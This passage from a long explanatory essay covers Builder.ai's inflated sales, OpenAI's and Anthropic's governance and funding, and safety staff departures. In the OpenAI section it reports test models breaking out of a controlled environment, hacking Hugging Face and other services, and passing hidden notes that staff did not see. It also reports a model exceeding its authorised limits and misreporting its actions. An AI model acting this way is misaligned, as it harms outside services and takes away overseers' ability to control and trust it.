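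Some of the gap may come from what the company counted as a sale. If a customer signs a $100,000 contract for an app, pays $10,000 and then cancels, a company that counts the full contract as a sale books $100,000 but earns only a fraction of it. *Builder.ai faced US probe before company collapsed, reports say* (Nicol-Schwarz, 2025) cites Financial Times reporting that customers left some of Builder.ai's booked sales unpaid for very long periods and that an internal investigation found evidence of "potentially bogus" sales.

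### The loan and the bankruptcy

Loan agreements contain covenants, which are promises such as keeping a minimum amount of cash or giving the lender accurate accounts. If the borrower breaks one, the lender can usually demand immediate repayment. Builder.ai's covenants are not public, but according to BeBeez, its creditors alleged that it had breached its loan agreements. They declared a default. Viola took $37 million from the company's accounts and left it with $5 million, Ratia said in Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025).

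Ratia blamed the lenders. In a memo to investors, he wrote that the turnaround had been on track and that revenue for the quarter had already exceeded expectations. His own cash figures suggest the company was in trouble anyway. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that he told staff Builder.ai had $7 million when he arrived and that he had raised $75 million more. If $42 million was left just before the seizure, the company had spent about $40 million in under three months. At that rate, the rest would have lasted about three more months, though Ratia had cut some 270 of 770 jobs in April. Builder.ai also owed Amazon $85 million and Microsoft $30 million.

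The company announced its insolvency on 20 May 2025. In early June its American parent, still called Engineer.ai, filed for Chapter 7 liquidation in Delaware, in which a trustee sells the company's assets and divides the proceeds among its creditors (Zigterman, 2025, *AI Coding App Co. Hits Ch. 7 After Legal Challenges*). The filing listed more than 200 creditors, liabilities of up to $100 million and assets of less than $10 million, according to BusinessCloud (2025). The reported debts to Amazon and Microsoft alone exceed $100 million, so other companies in the group may owe part of them.

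Two months later, about 200 former employees in Britain could not claim redundancy pay from the government because Builder.ai had not appointed administrators there, BusinessCloud reported. A marketing firm that said the British subsidiary owed it money asked the High Court to wind up the subsidiary, and a hearing was set for 10 September 2025, according to The Gazette's *Petitions to Wind Up (Companies)* (2025). That November, Endole's company database entry, *Engineer.Ai Global Limited*, still listed the subsidiary as active.

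### Alleged circular billing with VerSe

Two companies can inflate their revenue by billing each other. If one pays the other $10 million for advertising and the other pays $10 million back for software, neither ends up with more cash, but each reports $10 million more revenue. This practice, called round-tripping, is deceptive if the services are fake.

Sun, Bergen and Purnell reported in *Builder.ai faked business with Indian firm VerSe to inflate sales, sources say* that Builder.ai and VerSe Innovation, which owns the Indian news app Dailyhunt, billed each other for roughly equal amounts between 2021 and 2024. Builder.ai collected nearly $60 million for services such as app development and sent money back for services such as marketing. The journalists had seen documents, and people with direct knowledge told them that in many cases neither company had provided anything.

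VerSe's co-founder Umang Bedi called the allegation "absolutely baseless and false". VerSe said that outside organisations had verified the services and that the amounts did not routinely match. Bedi also showed a reporter records of monthly cloud usage and Builder.ai's invoices, according to Manchanada in *VerSe denies revenue manipulation charges, calls claims baseless and defamatory*. Builder.ai declined to comment on VerSe, but it and Duggal had earlier denied any misreporting, according to NeuronFeed.

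Even if all these invoices were fake, they would explain only a small part of the overstatement. Sixty million dollars over four years averages $15 million a year, while Builder.ai's 2023 figure fell by $135 million. BusinessCloud mentions a figure of $180 million, but that would still average only $45 million a year.

### What the software did and what people did

After the collapse, dozens of news outlets reported that Natasha, Builder.ai's AI, was really 700 programmers in India pretending to be a machine. The Financial Times traced the story to a social media post by a cryptocurrency enthusiast. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, had repeated the claim but withdrew it after speaking to people who had worked on the product. Its correction, *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”*, describes a working code generator built by about 15 engineers, most of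 them in Britain.

The generator turned a customer's idea into tasks and used language models, including GPT and Claude, to plan the code for each one. It wrote the tests first, then the code, and submitted the code for review only if it passed. The process took a few minutes. By 2024, hiring hundreds of people to imitate such a system would have made little sense, because a language model was faster and cheaper.

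People still did much of the work on customers' apps. Builder.ai used between 500 and 1,000 developers from outsourcing firms in India, Vietnam, Romania and elsewhere, and had more than 500 apps in progress in 2024. The company was open about using them, and told customers in 2021 that Natasha worked with a "network of geeks". Some of these developers billed for hours they had not worked, and a former product director said the company took nearly two years to get this under control.

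Builder.ai also employed about 300 engineers of its own, who built in-house versions of products such as Zoom and Slack that the company could have bought. One former engineer thought this lack of focus had contributed to its failure. A company with less money might have had to choose sooner between selling a code generator and selling custom apps.

The former engineers had their own reputations to protect, but their technical account is detailed and far more credible than the viral story. It does not show whether Builder.ai exaggerated how much of each app its AI produced.

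### Warnings before the collapse

In 2019, the Wall Street Journal reported that Engineer.ai relied on human engineers for most of the coding it advertised as AI-assisted. Robert Holdheim, a former chief business officer, had sued the company earlier that year, alleging that Duggal had told investors a product was 80% finished when work on it had barely begun. Investors put in most of their money after these claims became public.

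The chief financial officer, Andres Elizondo, left in 2023, and Builder.ai never replaced him. In March 2024 the Financial Times reported that Indian investigators had named Duggal as a suspect in a money-laundering case involving one of his earlier companies. Builder.ai's general counsel said Duggal was only a witness. Inc42's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Cofounders Booked In Two Separate Criminal Cases* reported that the accounting firm EY had named Duggal UK entrepreneur of the year in November 2023. A former engineer told The Pragmatic Engineer that an EY award was one reason he had trusted the company's leaders.

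The clearest warning about sales was in the accounts that the British subsidiary filed on a public register on 15 August 2024. They showed revenue of £23 million (about $28 million) for the year to March 2023. Two months later, the lenders made their loan after seeing a forecast almost eight times as high. The accounts were old and did not cover the whole group, so they did not prove the forecast wrong, but they gave the lenders good reason to ask where the other sales came from.

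Paul Goldwin of the accounting firm PKF Littlejohn signed those accounts. He had previously been a director of a company Duggal ran, according to Bloomberg's *Builder.ai ex-CFO subpoenaed for auditor communications*. A governance specialist told Bloomberg that this "doesn't look good". PKF Littlejohn said Goldwin did not know Duggal personally and had joined that board only to make sure the company filed its accounts on time. The revenue he approved at Builder.ai's subsidiary was in any case much closer to the restated sales than to the figures given to the board.

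### What the board could see

Duggal's management team gave the directors inflated figures, but the directors could have asked how much cash customers had paid. They also knew the company had no chief financial officer. Microsoft was a supplier with a large unpaid bill, and QIA owned shares in both Builder.ai and VerSe, so each had some information that other investors lacked. Neither has publicly explained what it knew.

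Nineteen months after the $250 million round, the company was short of cash and Duggal, its founder, needed more money. The board became suspicious and removed him about two months later.

No known document or testimony shows that an investor asked Builder.ai to inflate its sales. Open's *Builder.ai and the Unravelling of a Startup Dream* suggests that the VerSe invoices raised revenue just in time for important funding rounds. This timing is weak evidence of a motive, because the alleged billing lasted four years and would have overlapped with any round in that period.

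The forecast that Builder.ai gave its lenders is more directly tied to funding, since the company used it to obtain a loan. Growth also mattered to the valuation. Builder.ai's $1.5 billion valuation was about eight times its original sales figure for 2023, but 33 times the restated one. Managers who have promised fast growth can rush a product, as employees said happened at Uber and Cruise, or misstate the results. Engineers may notice that a car brakes late, but they rarely see the accounts. Three former Builder.ai engineers said they had noticed no warning signs.

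Companies can make such misstatements without raising a very large round. In *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024), the US Department of Justice announced fraud charges against Joanna Smith-Griffin, whose education startup, AllHere, had raised far less than $100 million.

### Investigations at the end of 2026

Federal prosecutors in Manhattan ordered Builder.ai to hand over financial statements and a customer list shortly before it collapsed, according to Bloomberg's *US sought Builder.ai data over inflated sales*. At an airport near Dallas in August 2025, FBI officers gave Elizondo a subpoena concerning possible wire fraud, securities fraud and conspiracy. A person familiar with his situation told Bloomberg that he was not a suspect and was cooperating. As of early December 2026, prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone over Builder.ai's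 sales.

Duggal faces a separate case in India. In April 2026 the country's financial crime agency filed a criminal complaint accusing him of benefiting from money siphoned out of Videocon, a bankrupt electronics group, according to Laffaz's *India’s ED Files Criminal Complaint Against Builder.ai Founder Sachin Dev Duggal* (2026). The alleged payments went to him and his earlier business, Nivio, mostly before Builder.ai existed. His representative called the charges baseless, and a court must accept the complaint before he is formally accused.

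### Should large private companies publish audited accounts?

The law professor Jennifer Fan argued in *Regulating Unicorns* (2016) that private companies worth over $1 billion should have to disclose more. They can be as important as listed companies, yet their employees and buyers of resold shares may know very little about them. Renee Jones, another law professor, proposed tightening the rules that let large companies stay private in *The Unicorn Governance Trap* (2017). Listed companies publish audited accounts and also face short sellers, who profit when a share price falls and so have a reason to look for fraud.

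The usual reply is that big investors can protect themselves, because they can demand audited accounts before they pay and walk away if the company refuses. Publishing accounts also costs money and helps competitors, and fraud is already illegal at private companies. Nor does listing guarantee honesty. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes an indictment of two former executives of iLearningEngines, an AI education company, for allegedly misleading investors and lenders about its finances for years. The company listed on Nasdaq in April 2024, but that August a short seller, Hindenburg Research, publicly challenged its revenue. Builder.ai was private, so nobody could bet against its shares in the same way.

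Builder.ai suggests that even sophisticated investors can need help. Its backers included a sovereign wealth fund, one of the world's largest software companies and a specialist lender, yet they relied on sales figures that were badly wrong. Its employees and small suppliers had even less chance of discovering that the figures were wrong.

The case is also awkward for supporters of disclosure, because British law already required the subsidiary to publish accounts. A private company there normally has nine months to file them, but Builder.ai's subsidiary took more than 16. A useful rule would have to cover the whole group and have a deadline that is enforced. With a nine-month limit, audited group accounts for 2023 would have been due by the end of September 2024, just before the lenders provided $50 million.

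## OpenAI: how investors' conditions changed the company's structure

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and changed its structure in 2019 and again in 2025 to raise money. Investors had written the second change into their terms. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but took him back within five days, although he owned no shares and had no extra votes. Builder.ai's directors, by contrast, forced out their chief executive permanently.

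### A charity that needed billions

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. As a nonprofit, OpenAI could accept donations but couldn't sell shares, and by 2019 its managers expected to need billions of dollars for computing power. That March they set up a company under the nonprofit's control that could pay investors a limited return. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

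Investors in this "capped-profit" company had few rights. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. The investment documents warned that it would be wise to treat the money "in the spirit of a donation". If the board put the mission first and the company lost value, investors could not demand their money back.

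Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and by early 2023 had promised about $13 billion in total. It received a licence to OpenAI's technology and a large share of future profits, up to a cap, but no board seat. The licence did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board alone would decide when the company had achieved it. Neither company announced any condition about OpenAI's structure or any right to a refund.

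Microsoft still had considerable practical power, because OpenAI trained and ran its models in Microsoft's data centres. Semafor reported in November 2023 that Microsoft had paid only a fraction of its latest $10 billion investment, much of which was computing power instead of cash.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman and removed his co-founder Greg Brockman as chair. The chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had led the push to dismiss Altman, according to Fortune (2024). The directors' stated reason was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but they gave no examples at the time.

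Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

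The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and investors had no vote. But on the night of 19 November Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group, and OpenAI's employees soon heard that Microsoft had jobs for them too. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned.

Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was arranging a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. An engineer with $3 million of equity might have been weeks away from selling some of it, but if most of her colleagues left for Microsoft, Thrive would have had little reason to buy. Signing the letter pressured the board to accept its demands, which could save the sale, and Microsoft's offer meant she would have a job if the board refused.

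Nobody knows how many people signed for that reason. Many employees were loyal to Altman, the board had not explained itself, and it is hard to be one of the few who refuse. Altman returned on 21 November, and the tender offer went ahead. Toner, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley left the board, and Microsoft later gained a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or finances. It also criticised the old board for acting hastily and giving Altman no chance to respond.

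OpenAI published a summary but not the full report, so outsiders can't see how WilmerHale dealt with Toner's complaint about safety information. The two accounts are compatible, because a director can stop trusting a chief executive over what he told her about safety reviews without believing that any particular product is dangerous.

Travis Kalanick lost his job at Uber when major investors turned against him, even though he had contractual control of three board seats. Altman kept his job at OpenAI without such a contract, because the people whose work gave the company its value were ready to leave with him.

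### Two rounds with a deadline

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Under the reported terms, investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure as a for-profit company within two years. OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024, so it would probably have had to raise more money to repay them.

The next round, in March 2025, was for up to $40 billion, most of it from SoftBank, at a valuation of $300 billion. SoftBank disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. The terms of each financing differed in what investors could do if they were disappointed:

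| Financing | Condition | If OpenAI did not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| First capped-profit investors, 2019 | None | No right to a refund |
| Microsoft, 2019 to 2023, about $13 billion | None announced | No announced right to a refund |
| October 2024, $6.6 billion | Restructure within two years | Investors could reportedly ask for their money back |
| March 2025, up to $40 billion | Restructure by 31 December 2025 | The total could fall to $20 billion |
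| Amazon's second payment, 2026, $35 billion | An undisclosed milestone or a stock market listing | Amazon could keep the money |

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to become a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would own shares but give up control. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, supervise charities and could have challenged the plan in court. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

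SoftBank did not withdraw, so investors seem to have cared more about removing the cap on their profits than about ending the nonprofit's control. The original plan would have done both.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, two months before SoftBank's deadline. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the company's valuation then of $500 billion. The Foundation also received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

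In return, the Foundation lost its claim to everything above the old caps. That claim would have been worth nothing unless OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, in which case it might have been worth trillions of dollars. The exchange gave the Foundation more certain wealth but moved much of the largest possible gain to shareholders.

Microsoft renegotiated its rights at the same time. An independent panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to GeekWire.

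### Safeguards from the attorneys general

The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring in exchange for written commitments. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This goes further than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors.

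The Foundation also kept a safety and security committee that can stop the release of a model. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is on the Foundation's board and may attend the company's board meetings, but he is not a member of the company's board. OpenAI agreed to stay in California and to give the attorneys general advance notice of major governance changes.

These are stronger formal powers than any other safety body in the preceding cases is known to have had. However, when the restructuring took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so using them would mean acting against a company they were helping to run. If the directors dismissed a popular chief executive, they would also face employees with far more money at stake than in 2023.

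Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had given it $38 million in its early years, challenged the change in court. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The verdict was advisory, and the judge accepted it on 18 May 2026.

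The jury found only that Elon Musk had missed a three-year deadline. It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, although the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Fortune, 2026).

### What Amazon's $50 billion depended on

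OpenAI announced a $110 billion round in February 2026, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Later investors brought the total to the $122 billion KPMG counted. GeekWire reported $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. *OpenAI Raised 110 Billion Is That Really Venture Capital* (Walker, 2026) gave $30 billion for each of the three, which would total only $90 billion.

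Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) supports the higher figure. It describes an agreement to buy about 21.8 million shares first and another 50.9 million later. GeekWire gives the prices as $15 billion and $35 billion, or about $688 a share in both cases.

Under the contract, Amazon could buy the remaining $35 billion of shares whenever it liked, although press reports had suggested that the investment depended on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI. Amazon had to buy the shares if OpenAI gave notice of a planned listing or if a "mandatory funding" event occurred, but it blacked out the definition of that event. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer signing deals "that stop when AGI gets reached", which makes an AGI condition less likely but does not reveal what the event was.

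If neither event happened, Amazon's obligation would end on 31 December 2028. GeekWire reported that it would also end if the companies' separate business partnership ended. Amazon could not reclaim the first $15 billion just because the second payment never fell due. OpenAI therefore risked losing future money, whereas after the 2024 round it had reportedly risked having to repay money it had already spent.

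Amazon had paid its full $50 billion investment by the beginning of August 2026, although OpenAI had not gone public. Amazon sent $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after the end of June, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026). OpenAI may have reached the undisclosed milestone, or Amazon may have chosen to pay early. If the milestone was technical, OpenAI's engineers could have been working towards a target worth $35 billion, but nobody outside the two companies can check this.

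### What safety staff said, and what it could cost them

In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to Superalignment, a team that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, according to Lawfare. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

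Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left a month earlier, later estimated that about half of OpenAI's 30 or so AGI safety staff had gone. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about AGI's risks, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence. His concerns had begun before Altman's dismissal, but grew when safety-minded directors were removed afterwards. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

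Some former employees had a strong financial reason to stay silent. Vox reported in May 2024, in an article archived by Longterm Wiki, that departing employees had to promise never to criticise OpenAI or risk losing their vested equity, the share-based pay they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Former employees also feared that OpenAI could exclude them from tender offers, leaving them with valuable equity they couldn't sell.

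Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. OpenAI dropped the clause and released former employees from their promises not to criticise the company. The agreements make it hard to interpret former employees' earlier silence, because those who did not criticise the company may have been satisfied or may have been protecting their equity.

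The evidence about rushed testing comes mostly from unnamed employees and testers. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into a week, and that staff had received invitations to the launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automation had made testing faster.

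Software can run thousands of checks overnight, so a shorter test isn't necessarily worse. But automated checks mainly find problems someone has thought to look for, and outside experts need time to find the others.

By August 2026 Heidecke had left too, along with the head of ethics and two other senior people who had worked on safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). David Robinson left that autumn. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. His criticism carries more weight than most because he knew what the company had promised.

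Robinson wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and needs safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, watching for problems and then improving its protections. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him arguing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable.

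An OpenAI spokesperson replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company also said it was tightening security in its research systems and working more with outside testers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

These accounts describe the haste at OpenAI much more clearly than its causes. Leike blamed a focus on products, and Robinson blamed a habit of learning from failures. Neither is known to have described an investor asking for a faster launch. Competition with Google and Anthropic or the managers' own ambition could have produced the same hurry. Still, OpenAI needed rising revenue to justify each new valuation, which gave its managers reason to worry about launch dates even if investors never mentioned them.

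### The pause in August 2026

OpenAI's strongest reply to its critics is that it recently stopped some valuable work. In July 2026, models it was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the AI agents had been leaving one another notes on a message board for months without OpenAI's staff knowing. OpenAI had been monitoring only what it considered the riskiest work. Like Uber, OpenAI had plenty of money for better supervision but had not put it in place.

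Meanwhile another model, Astra, was proving unusually good at hacking. The main events were:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July to August | Paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and said its largest planned run was still on hold |
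| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |
| Late September | Dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra |

The pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) described a two-week halt to this training for the company's latest models, while smaller runs and other research continued. The largest run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI called that run "planned" in August but said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had "restarted" it, so it is unclear how far the run had got before the hold.

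Forlini reports that the two-week pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped parts of its development over safety, and that the Preparedness Framework committed it to do so once a model reached the Critical level. But OpenAI also cited the Hugging Face attack and began the pause in response to it, so its own rules explain only part of the decision. These details come from OpenAI, and no outside body has published an inspection of its training records.

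OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" from the pause, and estimated that its new monitoring would need about 20% extra computing power on the work it covers. Staff who receive a serious alert are now expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This gives them clearer power to halt work than Robbie Miller had at Uber.

The pause was also brief. OpenAI restarted the large run ten days after announcing the pause and released Astra six days later. Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework at the same time. The company could therefore change the rules it had to follow. OpenAI did not mention an order from the Foundation's safety committee in either of its longer statements about the pause.

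Dropping GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a planned product before the public had used it. Geo News reported in *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) that the model had exceeded its authorised limits in internal tests and failed to report its actions accurately. But a model that ignores instructions is also a poor product, and OpenAI had just released three others. Gangwar (2026) described OpenAI's release schedule that month as "breakneck" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

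Amazon's investment may have made it easier for OpenAI to pause. By the time OpenAI disclosed the pause, it had collected all $50 billion, so no payment from Amazon depended on the next model. But OpenAI was preparing to go public, and a delay could have worried future shareholders. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, the threat of losing staff, which had led to Altman's return in 2023, also helped slow the company in 2026.

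### What SB 53 gives employees

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected some of these employees, those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with power to investigate. The developer can't punish them for this or make them sign a contract that forbids it.

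The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

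Large developers, including OpenAI, must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform directors and officers every quarter. An engineer's warning should therefore reach the board even if her manager doesn't want it to. If she sues over retaliation and shows that her report contributed to it, the company faces the same high burden of proof as Figure does in Robert Gruendel's lawsuit.

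The protection doesn't cover contractors or most employees outside safety work, who must rely on the general laws that Gruendel is using. It also doesn't cover newspaper articles, so Robinson's essay would not have qualified, even though his job probably qualified.

An employee who had discovered the agents' hidden message board before the July attack might have struggled to show a danger on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion. She would have had a better chance if OpenAI's monitoring fell short of its published safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. But if the company had promised little about monitoring, she would have had little to report.

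## Anthropic: a company designed to limit investor power

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Fortune that the founders had left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan, 2026). The founders needed billions of dollars for computing power, but they set up the company so that its investors could not choose most of its directors. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, Amazon and Google together owned 28% of it but had no ordinary votes.

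The arrangement faced a serious test in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. The company blamed competition, and no investor is known to have asked for the change.

### Who elects the directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but directors elected by investors might still put profit ahead of its mission. In 2023 Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, and gave it a special class of stock that elects directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trust would choose one of five directors, then two, then three. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, these increases depended on dates and on how much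 money the company had raised, so the trust would gain power as investors put in more.

The board now has seven seats, and the trust has had the right to fill four of them since February 2026, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Just before the flotation, Anthropic also gave its co-founders a special share of their own. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed in order to go public, describes five classes of stock:

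| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | One per share, but together only 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
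| T | The trust (one share) | Elects four of the seven directors | No |

Public shareholders can vote on the other three directors and on general proposals, but the founders can normally outvote them. Anthropic warned buyers that they would generally be unable to change any result "regardless of how they vote" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The public's votes decide the result only if most of the founders cannot agree, because the founders' votes are then divided in the same proportions as those of Class A holders.

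The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Shareholders would then elect the three directors, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported that the board would switch to staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. The trust would keep its four seats.

This gives founders stronger control than shares with ten votes each. A founder with ten-vote shares loses power by selling enough of them or when the company issues new stock. Anthropic's founders could give away almost all their shares and still control the general vote. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned about 2% of the company before the IPO, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Anthropic has therefore limited investors' power partly by increasing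 the founders' power, which leaves the trust as the only check on the founders. Critics of very large rounds usually consider greater founder power a danger.

### How independent the trust is

In late October 2026, four of the trust's five seats were filled. The members were Neil "Buddy" Shah, the trust's chair, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic says the trustees' expertise includes AI safety, but none of the four is best known for work in that field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

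Existing trustees choose new ones, and each serves a one-year term that the others can renew. Investors have no part in this, but managers are closer to it because the founders helped select the first trustees. The vacant seat belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, who left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who may later want an executive job has a reason to stay on good terms with the executives, even if he owns no shares, though there is no sign that Cuéllar did the founders any favours as a trustee.

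The trust's majority also depends on a single seat. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one of its four seats and put the decision to a vote of employees. It can do the same if the trust removes that director without alleging misconduct. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on the committee. If that director sided with the three whom the founders elect, the trust's other directors would lose four to three.

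In practice, the trust has rarely had four directors in office. It appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, lists him alongside Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell as the trust's directors and notes that a fourth, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. The trust had not replaced Kreps by late October. That left three trust directors and three others, and under the charter then in force the chief executive broke ties. The trust's directors had apparently outnumbered the others for only a few weeks, and the trustees could have restored that majority at any time by filling the seat.

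### Who can change the arrangement

The rules for changing the trust were unclear from the beginning. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it. The 2023 design let a large enough supermajority of stockholders do this without the trustees' consent, but Anthropic did not publish the required percentage. If the threshold were, say, 75%, Amazon and Google might have been able to block a change but not force one.

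The charter that loops examined in October 2026 was harder to get around, because converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. If there was a way to dissolve the trust without its consent, it had to be in the separate trust agreement, which was not public.

The flotation gave employees a role in Anthropic's governance. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote on some of these questions, unlike the OpenAI employees who threatened to leave in 2023. Many of them also own shares in the company whose governance they would be voting on.

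### Six years of funding and a stock market listing

Anthropic's main rounds show how quickly its need for money grew:

| Date | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | $450 million | Not announced |
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| November 2026 (flotation and private sale) | Nearly $120 billion | About $1.5 trillion at the offer price |

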